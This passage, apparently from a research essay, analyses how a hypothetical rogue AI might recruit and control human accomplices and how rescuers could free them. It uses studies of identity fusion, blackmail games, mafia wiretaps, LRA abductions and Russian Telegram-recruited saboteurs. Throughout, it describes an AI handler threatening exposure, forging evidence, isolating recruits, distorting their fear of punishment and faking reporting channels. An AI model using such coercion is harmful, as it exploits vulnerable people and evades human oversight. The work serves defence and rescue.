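He could also fuse with the cause. Researchers still argue about how much causes matter compared with comrades. In *Devoted actors*, a reply to the Libyan survey, Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014) pointed out that fighters say they are fighting for something greater than their friends. American soldiers in Vietnam dismissed talk of democracy as "crap", but they thought their enemies fought so bravely because they believed in something. Jihadists in Spanish prisons reported more fusion with their religion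 than with other Muslims, and more willingness to make sacrifices for it.

Whether an accomplice is fused with the AI or with its cause would make a difference to a rescuer. An accomplice fused with the AI might have no reason to keep helping if someone shut it down. One fused with its cause could carry on without it, or work for another handler that claimed to serve the same cause.

### How fusion weakens

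Swann and colleagues no longer call fusion irrevocable, as they originally did, but they still think it is hard to undo. Average fusion with Spain fell when the country had a royal corruption scandal and two attempts by one of its regions to secede. But people felt as close to other Spaniards as before and were just as willing to fight and die for Spain.

Betrayal seems to damage fusion more when it is personal. Mosab Hassan Yousef, a Hamas member, broke with the organisation after seeing that its leaders were hurting their own people. Jihadists in prison have said they left because their comrades did not live up to the values that had attracted them. In an experiment, asking people to recall something that had made them question their relationship with their group made them feel less fused with it at that moment, but did not reduce their more lasting sense of fusion.

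Telling people that their group is bad is riskier. When researchers showed counter-arguments to people at the highest risk of radicalisation, support for the extremist group went up. The chapter by Swann and colleagues suggests that the source of the doubts matters, because the people in the first experiment came up with their own. A rescuer might therefore do better to ask an accomplice whether the AI has ever lied to him than to lecture him on misalignment. If investigators have the AI's messages to other accomplices, he could read what it promised them and draw his own conclusions.

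Separating people from their group has had mixed results. Prison appeared to reduce fusion among a small group of jihadist women but not among men. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik said that solitary confinement had made him more radical. After the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, former fighters who kept in touch with old comrades held more extreme views than those who didn't, although the more extreme ones may have been keener to stay in touch. If an accomplice talks to his AI handler by phone, taking the phone away separates them only until he gets it back.

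Family is the most promising alternative attachment. Most people are already fused with their families, and even among front-line fighters in Libya, more than half did not put their battalion first. Many former terrorists say they left when they started a family of their own. Yousef found a replacement in a Christian Bible group, and a British project has tried to replace prisoners' ties to gangs with ties to a local football club. The advantage of replacing a tie is that the person always has something to belong to.

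However, relatives who belong to the movement can keep people in it. *'Like flesh and a nail'*, a study of women who fought in Bosnia and Nepal, describes a Nepali fighter who had married within the insurgency and had a daughter. Her ties to her husband, daughter and comrades affected whether she felt able to leave. An AI's accomplice is less likely to be in that position, since his wife and children probably know nothing about his involvement. They could be a strong reason to stop, but he would first have to tell them what he has done.

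An accomplice who is fused with an AI may be able to give up the crimes and still care about it. Fused people are most dangerous when they think the thing they love is under threat, so he might stop if someone trying to help him leave could truthfully promise that nobody would delete the AI.

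## Fear of punishment and compromising information

An accomplice who no longer cares about the AI may still be afraid to leave. The economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying problem in 1960 with the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his captive, but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper can't rely on that promise because the captive will have no reason to keep it once he is free.

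*Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) quotes Schelling's solution. If the captive has done something he could be blackmailed for, he can confess it to the kidnapper. If he hasn't, he can commit a crime in front of the kidnapper "to create the bond that will ensure his silence". After the captive goes home, each man has a reason to stay silent, because the other could expose him in return.

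The kidnapper has gained compromising information, meaning evidence of a person's wrongdoing that someone else could pass to those who would punish it. This gives the captive a reason to stay silent, but not to work for the kidnapper. Similarly, an AI may have no reason to expose an accomplice who stops answering its messages and tells nobody, because he has done it little harm. To keep him working, it would have to threaten to expose him if he stopped, as some handlers who hire saboteurs online have done.

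Reporting the AI is harder for an accomplice than quitting quietly, because his best evidence against it may also incriminate him, even if the AI never threatens him. Fear of punishment for a past crime therefore probably stops more people from reporting the AI than from quitting. Those who quit without reporting it are no longer helping the AI, but they are witnesses whom investigators don't know about.

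### A game about sharing loot

The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Wojtek Przepiorka turned Schelling's idea into a game that two strangers play once. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to join a venture such as a robbery. If either stays out, both keep €4.50. If both join, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, which gives each of them €6.50, or run off with it, which gives the guard €8.50 and the partner −€1.

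Suppose both players would run off if they got the chance. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.75 on average, which is less than the 4.5 for staying out. So two selfish players who understand the game will stay out, although both would do better by robbing the bank and sharing the money.

Now suppose each has evidence of something the other did earlier, and can use it to impose a penalty of 4 on a partner who runs off. Running off then yields 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, which is less than the 6.5 from sharing. Both can join, because whoever guards the loot will want to share it.

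*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) shows that the threat of losing something keeps a person honest only if they would lose more than they would gain by cheating. Here the guard would lose 4 by cheating and gain 2 (8.5 − 6.5). An accomplice who dreads the next job and would lose only a small fine could decide to leave and pay it.

The partner must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the game, punishing someone costs €0.50 and doesn't bring the loot back, so a purely selfish player wouldn't do it. If a share v of players would pay for revenge, running off is worth 8.5 − 4v on average, which is less than 6.5 only if v is more than a half. There is some evidence that people do pay. In Maria Bigoni and colleagues' experiment on price-fixing, participants reported partners who broke the agreement, although reporting them was costly.

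A handler faces the same decision. Exposing an accomplice who has left won't bring him back, and it may give the police a lead. It makes more sense if other accomplices will hear about it and be frightened. But an AI that keeps its accomplices apart, so that nobody sees anyone else quit, also prevents them from seeing anyone punished. It could tell them it had sent a deserter to prison, but they would have to take its word for it.

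### What the students did

Gambetta and Przepiorka ran the game with 186 students at the University of Bologna. In each of the first eight rounds, the students played with a different random partner and chose in advance what to do if the coin made them the guard. The researchers then labelled the 94 students who had chosen to run off at least three times "hawks", and the other 92 "doves". The students didn't know about the labels in advance, so the hawks gave themselves a bad record without meaning to.

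The students then played another 18 rounds in one of two conditions, with or without a penalty. In the first nine, the computer showed each player's label to the partner. In the last nine, players chose whether to show it. In the penalty condition, a player could pay €0.50 to take €4 from a partner known to be a hawk. Nobody could penalise a dove, or a hawk who had hidden the label. When two exposed hawks met, each could also choose to punish only if the other did.

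The table shows how often players chose to join and share when both labels were visible. The percentages are converted from the regression results that Gambetta and Przepiorka published with the paper.

| Player and partner | Labels always shown, no penalty | Labels always shown, penalty | Labels shown by choice, no penalty | Labels shown by choice, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk with hawk | 23% | 39% | 10% | 67% |
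| Dove with dove | 63% | 79% | 63% | 75% |
| Dove with hawk | 19% | 50% | 13% | 38% |
| Hawk with dove | 36% | 30% | 27% | 48% |

The 67% is the most striking figure, since it is statistically indistinguishable from the doves' 75%, but it is also the least secure. The model predicted that hawks would show their labels more often when there was a penalty, because that was how they could win another hawk's trust. Instead, they showed them 22% of the time with a penalty and 44% without one. Doves showed theirs about 84% of the time in both conditions. So few hawks showed their labels to each other that the 67% seems to be based on only about a dozen decisions. Selection is also a problem, because the hawks who chose to show their labels may have been planning to share anyway.

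The rise from 23% to 39% is better evidence, because no hawk could hide in those rounds. With a penalty, the proportion of hawks who planned to run off from another hawk fell from 59% to 34%. Compromising information clearly changed what people did, but about a third of the hawks still planned to cheat a partner who could punish them.

Doves also became much more willing to work with hawks once the doves could punish them. This suggests that a handler might prefer a recruit with something to hide over one with a clean record, who may be nicer but whom the handler can't threaten with exposure.

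Gambetta and Przepiorka considered two other explanations. One was that hawks favoured other hawks as members of the same group, but without a penalty they were no more willing to share with them than before anyone had a label. The other was that the label changed how students saw themselves. If so, students who had only just qualified as hawks should have run off more in later rounds than those who had only just avoided the label, but they didn't do so noticeably. This is slight evidence against the idea that people live up to a bad reputation, though being called a hawk in a computer game is very different from having committed arson.

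The captive in Schelling's story commits a crime in order to be trusted, but the hawks in the experiment had misbehaved before they knew it could be useful. The students also risked a few euros and knew exactly what the penalty would be, while an accomplice risks years in prison and has to guess how likely that is.

### One-sided and mutual exposure

Exposure is one-sided if only one party has evidence against the other. Some criminal groups require newcomers to confess to a crime or commit one before joining, and the Yale student society Skull and Bones asks new members for a deeply embarrassing secret. Exposure is mutual if each party could ruin the other, as with Chinese businessmen who visit prostitutes together and most adulterers. Noel Biderman, who ran Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, advised customers to find someone "who's taking the same level of risk as you".

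Mutual exposure is hard to start because nobody wants to confess first, but once established it restrains both sides. One-sided exposure leaves the weaker party open to endless demands, so Gambetta and Przepiorka expect people to accept it only if they have a lot to gain. Their experiment fits this prediction. When doves could punish hawks but not the reverse, hawks stayed out of 55% of the ventures they could have had with doves, compared with 7% when there was no penalty.

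An AI would usually have the advantage over its accomplices. It can't go to prison, and it wouldn't need a confession to incriminate them, because it set the tasks and kept the messages and payment records. But an accomplice's phone might lead investigators to the servers the AI runs on, and if the AI exposed him, he would have a strong reason to hand the phone over. He may not realise how valuable his evidence is, and the AI would have no reason to tell him.

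Compromising information can't be handed back at the end of a deal the way a hostage can, because nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy. An AI could promise to delete its file on an accomplice after one last job, but other copies of the AI might still have it. This prolongs the threat but also weakens it, because the accomplice has less reason to obey if obeying won't make him safe.

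Raub points out that putting something at risk can also show what a person already intends. An employee who buys a house near the office probably wasn't planning to change jobs. Likewise, a recruit who agrees to burgle a laboratory to prove himself might have stayed anyway.

### When exposure is a real threat

Gambetta and Przepiorka argue that compromising information binds people only if the authorities are likely to punish the offence once someone reports it, and unlikely to discover it otherwise.

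The first condition fails where the authorities tolerate the crime. *Why should I trust you with my money?*, a study of illegal money transfers in China, includes visits to underground bankers in Zhuhai, on the border with Macau. One shop pretended to sell phone cases that were years out of date, but the bankers talked freely to the researchers and handed out business cards. Threatening to report one of them would probably achieve very little. The same would be true of an accomplice in a country whose government openly hosted the AI. His reasons for staying would not include fear of the local police.

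The second condition failed for Ashley Madison's customers in 2015, when hackers published their personal details. After that, mutual silence no longer protected the people who had relied on it.

It is less clear how the police would treat a tip from an AI. An AI could forge a recording, so detectives might give little weight to one that arrived anonymously. A signed lease or a bank transfer is easier to check. An AI might also use forgeries to threaten innocent people, who would be trapped if they doubted that anyone would believe them.

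### Comparing leaving with staying

An illustrative calculation combines the two conditions. Let F be the severity of the accomplice's punishment, qL the chance that he receives it if he leaves, and qS the chance that he receives it if he stays. With everything else equal, the expected harm to him is qL × F if he leaves and qS × F if he stays. His past crime therefore adds (qL − qS) × F to the expected harm of leaving rather than staying.

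If qL is 0.8, qS is 0.2 and F is 100, the accomplice's expected punishment is 80 if he leaves and 20 if he stays, so the crime adds 60 to his reasons to stay. Someone who had never broken the law would have no punishment to fear, and the difference would be zero, which makes the 60 a lock in the strict sense. The accomplice will leave only if his other reasons to go, such as a guilty conscience or a frightened wife, together outweigh that 60.

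| | Cost of leaving | Cost of staying | Added by the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| The punishment is half as severe again (F = 150) | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Police find more crimes themselves (qS = 0.6) | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Police act on fewer of the handler's tips (qL = 0.4) | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Harsher penalties give people who are already involved less reason to stop. Better detection doesn't have this drawback. It weakens the handler's threat, because an accomplice who expects the police to come anyway gains less by obeying. Gambetta and Przepiorka recommend it for this reason. They reject the alternative, punishing fewer of the offences that people report, because it would defeat the purpose of having laws.

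The result also depends on how far ahead the accomplice looks. Suppose the police have a 3% chance of discovering his crime in any month. The chance that they will have discovered it is about 20% after seven months and reaches 80% after nearly four and a half years. Staying will look much better than leaving to someone who thinks only about the coming winter, but someone who thinks about the next five years will see almost no advantage in it beyond delaying the punishment. A rescuer could make this argument without offering him anything.

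This sum leaves out several things. Staying usually means committing more crimes, which may or may not add to his sentence (the question of marginal deterrence). He might also fear the handler's revenge more than prison. *A matter of mistrust*, an article by the criminologist Paolo Campana in a magazine of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), gives the example of the Sicilian mafioso Tommaso Buscetta. His enemies murdered eight of his relatives, including two sons and a brother, during a mafia war in the early 1980s. He testified against the mafia anyway, and the mafia killed more of his family. Threats to relatives are meant to prevent such testimony, but after so many deaths the mafia had less left to threaten him with.

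Finally, the accomplice acts on his beliefs about the chances of punishment, and an AI could distort these beliefs as well as exaggerate the penalties. If it convinced him that leaving means certain imprisonment and that staying is completely safe, qL would be 1 and qS would be 0. The lock in the example would grow from 60 to 100, although his real situation had not changed. An hour with an independent lawyer might correct much of this distortion.

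### Two mafia groups on the telephone

Few real criminals give honest interviews, so it is hard to find out whether they bind each other in this way. Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, instead used police wiretaps of two groups that did not know the police were listening. One was a clan of the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples region, and the other was a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome in the 1990s.

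The transcripts covered about 1,370 contacts among 51 members of the Camorra clan and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group. Campana and Varese recorded how often each pair was in contact, what they discussed, whether they were related, and whether they had shared information about violent acts. They then tested whether pairs who had shared such information cooperated more, using frequency of contact to measure cooperation.

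They did, in both groups. The link was stronger than the link between kinship and cooperation, even in the Camorra clan, where family mattered a great deal. It also appeared in work that required no violence, such as laundering money or obtaining clean bank accounts. Men who plan a shooting together have to talk about it, but that alone wouldn't explain why they also worked together on bank accounts.

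Still, trust may have come first. A mafioso presumably talks about a murder only to someone he already trusts, and he would trust the same person with the bank accounts. A few months of wiretaps can show that shared secrets and cooperation go together, but not which caused the other. To find out, researchers would have to check whether pairs worked together more after one man learned of the other's crime by accident.

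The study also measured contact rather than loyalty. It did not test whether members who shared secrets were less likely to inform on each other, which is what the theory is about. Two men who each know about the other's murders may talk often because they feel they have to watch each other.

There is more direct evidence that one criminal believed in the method. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) quotes Campana and Varese on a Camorra clan boss who told his men to shoot together when they committed a murder, with everyone in the squad firing at least once. One good marksman could have killed the victim, so the extra shots look like a way of making everyone guilty. But the boss's belief that this prevents betrayal doesn't prove that it does, and most mafia violence has other purposes. The University of Oxford's *Discussing violence creates trust among gang members*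 lists running protection rackets and punishing misbehaviour among these, and describes the bond between members as a by-product.

An AI could give several accomplices a part in the same crime and let each of them know who the others were. Each accomplice could then incriminate the others, a mutual threat that the AI can't easily create between itself and a person. However, this would also mean that any one of them could identify the whole group to the police.

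### Recruits forced to kill

Mafiosi choose to join, so their loyalty may have come before their crimes. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that began fighting the Ugandan government in 1988, took most of its recruits by force. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman, 2013) estimates that it abducted 60,000 to 80,000 people, mostly adolescents. Its raiding parties took nearly everyone they found. Among young people born in the same place and year, household wealth, household education and being orphaned made little difference to the chance of abduction. Sympathy for the rebels therefore can't explain how these recruits ended up in the group.

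In a survey that included 688 former abductees, 26% said the LRA had forced them to harm or kill a civilian. For 12%, the victim was a relative or close friend. One said commanders ordered 22 new recruits to beat a man to death and later made them step over the body. Beber and Blattman argue that such acts tied recruits to the LRA because the recruits expected their families and villages to reject them.

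Commanders encouraged this expectation. They told recruits who had killed people that their communities would exile them, and that the rebels would hunt down anyone who fled. When the government offered an amnesty in 2000, the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, apparently banned radios to keep his troops from hearing about it. Commanders told those who had heard about the amnesty that it was a trick and that the army would kill them. In the earlier comparison's terms, the LRA was trying to keep recruits' estimates of qL high.

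Despite guards, beatings, lies and forced killings, about 82% of abductees eventually escaped and survived. Fewer than 1% were thought to still be with the group, and the rest had presumably died. The average stay was about nine months. These figures are encouraging for anyone who hopes to win accomplices back.

The survey can't show how much having killed prolonged recruits' time with the LRA. Beber and Blattman do not estimate this, and comparing recruits who had killed with those who hadn't would be misleading, because someone held for two years had far more time to be forced into a killing than someone who ran away in the first week. Younger recruits were more likely to have been forced to attack a relative, and they also stayed longer, about a year on average at ages 11 to 13 compared with four and a half months at ages 24 to 26. But children were easier to deceive, and fewer of them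 knew where they were when they escaped. Their age could explain both findings even if the violence had no effect on how long they stayed.

Fear wasn't the only thing that kept recruits in the LRA. Of those who stayed more than two months, 63% said they had at some point felt allegiance to the LRA or Kony, and 26% said they had at some point wanted to stay. One man who had started out pretending to be loyal said he "forgot the survival and became a part of them". People who stayed for years often described a moment when they realized that Kony's promises were false. One of them realized it partly because everyone abducted before him had already escaped.

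Unlike these recruits, an AI's accomplice could physically leave at any time, because nobody would be guarding him in the bush. But his fear of being rejected at home may be more realistic than theirs was, since many people will excuse a child whom rebels forced to kill, and a man who burgled a laboratory for money has no such excuse.

### Himmler's speeches at Posen

In October 1943, when Germany was losing the war, the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, gave two speeches in the occupied Polish city of Posen. On 4 October he told senior SS officers openly that the regime was exterminating the Jews, and added that they would never speak of it in public. Officers who had missed the speech received a copy and had to acknowledge it. Two days later he told Nazi party leaders, including its regional heads, about the extermination and defended the murder of children.

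*Himmler's Posen speech* argues that Himmler wanted to implicate everyone who heard him, so that they would find it harder to turn against the regime as the war went badly. Gitta Sereny, a biographer of the armaments minister Albert Speer, similarly attributed the speeches to Hitler's determination to make his supporters share the guilt. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*, by the historian Jason Dawsey, instead emphasizes ideology and self-justification in the speeches, in which Himmler praised his men for doing something terrible and staying "decent". He may well have meant both to implicate his listeners and to justify what his men had done.

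Historians infer from the timing and the audience that Himmler was trying to trap his listeners, though he doesn't say so in the quoted passages. The inference is weaker for the first speech, because he assumed that most of the SS officers had already seen heaps of corpses, and a speech could hardly have made them much guiltier. It is stronger for the speech to the party leaders, some of whom might otherwise have claimed after the war that they hadn't known. Speer insisted for the rest of his life that he had left before Himmler spoke, which suggests how much it mattered to be able to say so.

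Even if Himmler did intend to spread the guilt, there is no good evidence that this kept his listeners loyal. Testing that would require comparing their later loyalty with that of similar people who didn't hear him. Most of his audience had been committed Nazis for years and had plenty of other reasons to keep fighting.

The threat at Posen also differed from blackmail because it came from the Allies, who would punish the perpetrators if they won. The regime controlled the police and was not going to report anyone for murdering Jews. Like rulers who fight on in a losing war, people with this kind of guilt depend on victory for their safety, so no handler has to threaten to expose them.

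This kind of bond should weaken as defeat becomes certain, because staying then no longer protects anyone. In the comparison above, qS rises to equal qL, and an accomplice's best remaining hope may be to make a deal before the others do. In April 1945 Himmler, who was as guilty as anyone in the room at Posen, secretly offered to surrender to the Western Allies.

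## Saboteurs hired online by handlers they never meet

An AI's accomplice would know his handler only through messages, whereas Camorra bosses gave their orders in person and the LRA's commanders lived in the bush with their recruits. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, strangers on messaging apps, mostly Telegram, have paid, tricked or threatened hundreds of people across Europe into vandalism, arson and bombings. These recruits are the closest present parallel to people directed by an AI, because many never meet their handler or learn whom he works for.

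### Three fires in five days

Roman Lavrynovych, a young Ukrainian in south-east London, was looking for work in late 2024. According to The Insider's *"Young Russian diplomat" behind the 2025 arson attacks*, a Russian-speaking handler known as "El Money" found him in a group for Ukrainians seeking jobs in Britain. El Money first paid him to put up posters for Direct Action, which posed as a British far-right group but was run from Russia. The next task was anti-Islamic graffiti.

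An analysis in The Moscow Times describes how Lavrynovych's jobs got worse. El Money offered him £500 to spray a car with black paint. When an online acquaintance warned him that free cheese is found only in a mousetrap, Lavrynovych replied that this was England and no one cared.

On 8 May 2025 Lavrynovych set fire to a Toyota that had once belonged to Keir Starmer. El Money complained about the video and paid him nothing. Three nights later Lavrynovych set fire to the front door of a house divided into flats, and a resident had to escape onto the roof. The following night he did the same at a house Starmer still owned, where the prime minister's sister-in-law and her nine-year-old daughter were staying. Nobody was injured. El Money told him only after this fire that he had attacked the home of someone very important, and promised him money and a lawyer. Police arrested him on 13 May, and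 he never received the money. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

The jobs escalated, and the judge accepted that nobody had planned three arsons at the outset. But the escalation doesn't show that the earlier poster work made Lavrynovych willing to burn a house. He was so short of money that he couldn't always feed himself, and he might have accepted the car job in his first week. The foot-in-the-door effect also tends to fail when people are paid for the first favour.

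The court never established who El Money was. Burrows (2026), in *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*, quotes a retired counterterrorism commander who thought El Money was probably in Russia and that his methods closely resembled those of Russian intelligence. The commander's successor said police had no evidence of state backing. BBC journalists identified El Money as a young Russian diplomat, but no court has tested that claim.

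El Money's identity made no difference to Lavrynovych. In the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks, *Rex v Roman Lavrynovych, Petro Pochynok, Stanislav Carpiuc*, Mr Justice Garnham found that Lavrynovych never asked whose car it was or why El Money wanted it burned. An AI could have sent him the same messages, and he would probably have done the same things.

### Threats or money

Lavrynovych admitted setting the fires but said he had acted under threat. Sky News' *Sir Keir Starmer arson trial hears Ukrainian did a bad job* reports his testimony that he first turned down £3,000 in cryptocurrency for burning the car. Lavrynovych, who shared a flat with his grandmother, testified that El Money then claimed to know where he lived and said that refusing might be dangerous.

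The prosecution told jurors that police had recovered more than 300 messages between the two men over seven months. Pennink, Grandjean and Murphy-Johns report in *Arson attacks on Starmer property plotted by Russian-speaking ‘El Money’* that the prosecutor, Duncan Atkinson, said the messages showed a "good working relationship" and a man motivated by reward, not fear.

Atkinson also asked why Lavrynovych hadn't sought help once he was in a police station. Nation.Cymru's *Starmer arson accused quizzed over ‘golden opportunity’ to protect grandmother* (2026) reports that an officer had asked Lavrynovych whether anyone was pressuring him, and he had said no. He told the jury he had been afraid because the police sometimes "can't be on my side". When Atkinson suggested the threats were just a story, he answered, through an interpreter, "Yes, that is true". Moments later he said that El Money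 had threatened him but that he had also needed money for his family.

His silence in the police station is weaker evidence than Atkinson made it sound. Someone who feared a handler might well keep quiet, especially if he also feared the police. And 300 friendly messages can't rule out a threat that somebody deleted or made aloud. But Lavrynovych raised the threats only after denying everything, when they could help his defence.

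The judge, Garnham, called him "easily bought" and found that he had accepted the work for cash, without caring who was behind it. The mitigating factors Garnham listed include hunger, low intellectual functioning and a father in Ukraine who needed medical treatment, but not threats. Garnham had heard six weeks of evidence, so his view that money was the main motive is the best guide available.

El Money paid in arrears, which can keep a recruit from leaving in a way that wages alone do not. After the third fire Lavrynovych asked for his money several times. If he had broken off contact, he would have given up any chance of getting it, whereas a newcomer would have had no unpaid wages to lose. This hold lasts only as long as the recruit expects the handler to pay. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026) warns anyone who gets a similar offer that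 the promised money won't arrive.

### The helper who ran away

Lavrynovych took a helper, Petro Pochynok, to the first fire. Pochynok had agreed to come without knowing what the job was. Once the Toyota was on fire, Lavrynovych handed him a phone and asked him to film it. Pochynok filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran.

The seven months of smaller jobs that only Lavrynovych had done may not explain the difference between the two men, because he had also known about the fire in advance, agreed to it and expected to be paid, while Pochynok found out when he saw the flames. A third man, Stanislav Carpiuc, knew exactly what the plan was and was evidently willing to help with the first arson but not to commit it. He refused to take part himself, but he recruited Pochynok and later tried to collect the money.

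Pochynok's part in the plot ended when he ran away, but the next two fires still went ahead. Police arrested him 11 days later, after Lavrynovych had drawn him into a false alibi. He stood trial with the other two, and a jury acquitted him in June 2026. Carpiuc was sentenced to two years.

### Who the recruits are

*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation in The Hague, updates a dataset that the centre keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC. The dataset lists 151 incidents in Europe attributed to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland, 20 in France and 12 in the United Kingdom. The true number is probably higher. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but they rarely find out who was responsible.

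The dataset also covers 172 perpetrators. About 95% had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and 44 had a criminal record. Money was by far the most important motive. Only 26 clearly supported the Kremlin, and most of them were also paid.

The committed minority seem to have been believers before they took up sabotage. Some approached Russian intelligence themselves. One man who planned attacks on NATO bases in Germany had fought for a pro-Russian militia a decade earlier and was still in touch with his old commander. His case is an example of the selection effect, since his devotion came before the plot.

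The ICCT found that tasks often became more serious as pay rose, from small errands for very little money to major arson or explosives attacks. Because the pay rose too, recruits who went on to worse crimes may have been willing to commit them from the start for enough money. The dataset also leaves out people who put up a few posters and then stopped replying.

*The young agents of Russia*, an article on the website Justice Info, describes four 17-year-olds in northern Ukraine accused of burning railway equipment. All four took part in the first attack, for which the handler paid about $320. Only two went on the second, and a railway worker caught them. The article doesn't include the other two's reasons for staying away. Like Pochynok, they were able to stop but still faced charges.

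Recruits are less isolated than their nickname, "single-use agents", suggests. About 90% of the people in the ICCT's dataset acted with at least one other person, and friends often recruited each other. A handler who lets recruits bring friends gets more done, but each friend might refuse, run away or talk.

### Eighteen thousand reports

Ukraine has more cases than any country in the ICCT's dataset. Perepechko (2025) reports in *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation* that authorities had detained more than 700 people for espionage, arson and bombings organised remotely from Russia. About 175 were under 18. A spokesman for the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) said that most had acted knowingly and that handlers had deceived the rest.

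Newer figures are higher. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) reports that the SSU counted 365 minors recruited by Russia between 2024 and 2026. They made up 26.4% of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380. Prosecutors had charged only 45 minors since the full-scale invasion began, and courts had convicted 23 of them. Some of the others may have been too young to charge, or the SSU and prosecutors may count differently.

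The police separately count terrorist attacks that Russian handlers organised through Ukrainians. Kravchenko (2026), in *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel*, reports nine in 2024 and 61 in 2025, of which police stopped 27 during preparation. By August 2026 there had been another 31, and police had prevented 14 more.

In December 2024 the SSU launched "Burn the FSB-man" (the FSB is Russia's Federal Security Service), a Telegram chatbot where anyone who gets a suspicious offer can report the recruiter. It had received 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and more than 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports*. The SSU also sends officers into schools. A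 few days after one such visit in the Ternopil region, a student reported being approached, which prevented a crime and let investigators identify the handler. InternetUA's *Росія вербує українських підлітків для диверсій* (2026) reports that 285 children and their parents had gone to the police about recruitment attempts by December 2026.

These numbers are good evidence that many people will report a recruiter if reporting is easy, but much weaker evidence about accomplices who want to leave. The SSU asks people to come forward before any crime has happened, and someone who has only received an offer has little to confess. Nobody has published how many of the 18,000 had already completed a task. Ukrainian law exempts from prosecution some recruits who report themselves, but a frightened 16-year-old may not know that.

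The SSU also uses its publicity to try to convince recruits that they will be caught. In material from the start of the campaign, it claimed that investigators find all the perpetrators. Kravchenko puts the share of attacks solved in 2026 at 80%, which is still high. A recruit who believes the publicity has less reason to think that continued obedience will keep him safe. But an exaggerated claim could backfire if he knows someone the police never found.

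Russia has responded by copying the chatbot. The SSU warns of fake versions whose names differ from the real one by a letter or an underscore. It doesn't say what happens to messages sent to them, but a report sent to a fake wouldn't reach the authorities. At worst, an accomplice who confessed to one would reveal to his handler's employers that he wanted to leave and give them new compromising information. An AI could probably produce hundreds of these copies. Accomplices would then need a way to reach the authorities that nobody can fake, such as walking into a police station.

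### Prosecutions that don't exist

The SSU (2026) describes a scheme that blackmails people over invented offences, whereas blackmail usually depends on something the victim has done. Callers pose as officers of the SSU or the police and accuse people of offences such as buying medicine from Russian websites. They send a forged summons by messaging app, then offer to have the case dropped in return for tasks ranging from carrying a parcel to setting fire to an army vehicle or preparing a bombing. In 2026 the SSU and the police uncovered dozens of attempts to recruit people by impersonating officials.

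The scheme began as ordinary fraud. Kravchenko reports that police are investigating 449 cases in which callers used fake accusations to extort money, and that handlers now use the same script to recruit. In October 2026 the SSU detained a 17-year-old over fires that destroyed or damaged a logistics company's lorries near Kyiv. 24 Канал's *Российские спецслужбы, выдавая себя за СБУ, заставили подростков совершить диверсии* (2026) reports that Russian agents posing as the SSU had blackmailed him into setting the fires.

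At first, the victim isn't trapped by anything they have done, because the caller can frighten someone who never bought the medicine as easily as someone who did. Once the victim burns a lorry, the handler no longer needs the forged summons, because there is a real crime to report. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) reports that, according to police, handlers usually draw recruits into more serious crimes and then use threats or blackmail to control them.

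Victims are therefore much better off seeking help before the first task, when a call to the real SSU would expose the trick without incriminating them, than afterwards, when they would have to confess to what they had done. A campaign that teaches people to check any accusation with the agency that supposedly made it could free many victims before they carry out a task. The SSU already tells the public that it never sends official documents through messaging apps.

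Some recruits feel no fear because they think they are helping their own side. LB.ua describes callers who tell people, mostly over 70, that Ukraine's security service (the SSU) needs them for an important mission against a traitor. When officers detained one retired soldier, he could not believe that he hadn't been working for Ukraine. People in his position have no reason to go to the authorities, because they think the authorities are giving them their orders. An AI could deceive someone in the same way by posing as a police officer or a safety researcher. Its victim would need proof of the deception more than an offer of leniency.

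### The same accusations from Russia

Almost all these figures come from one side in a war. Ukrainian officials have an interest in blaming Russia for arson by Ukrainians, and suspects have an interest in saying that somebody forced them. Few outsiders can check the phones and chat logs.

Russia makes nearly identical accusations. Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage* reports that Russian authorities have detained 46 people aged 12 to 22 who used a popular dating chatbot since July 2025. Russian investigators say that Ukrainian agents befriended them by posing as young women, and that other agents then posed as Russian law enforcement officers and pressured them into arson and attacks on police.

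Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026) cites an independent tally by the Russian outlet Mediazona of minors held over alleged attacks since the full-scale invasion began. The youngest was 11, and the most common charge was burning the cabinets that hold railway signalling equipment. The tally counts detentions, so it can't show who directed the children or whether they were guilty.

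Both countries may be using the method, or each may be describing its own suspects in the terms that suit it best. Convictions don't fully show which is true, because neither country's courts are working in normal conditions. The London trial is better evidence on individual motives because defence lawyers could challenge the messages in open court, though it revealed almost nothing about the handler.

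### Recruits a handler can afford to lose

In March 2025 two boys aged 15 and 17 carried a homemade bomb towards the railway station in the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk. They had taken the job through Telegram. According to the SSU, Ukraine's security service, the handler tracked them and set off the bomb when they arrived. The younger boy died, and the other lost both legs.

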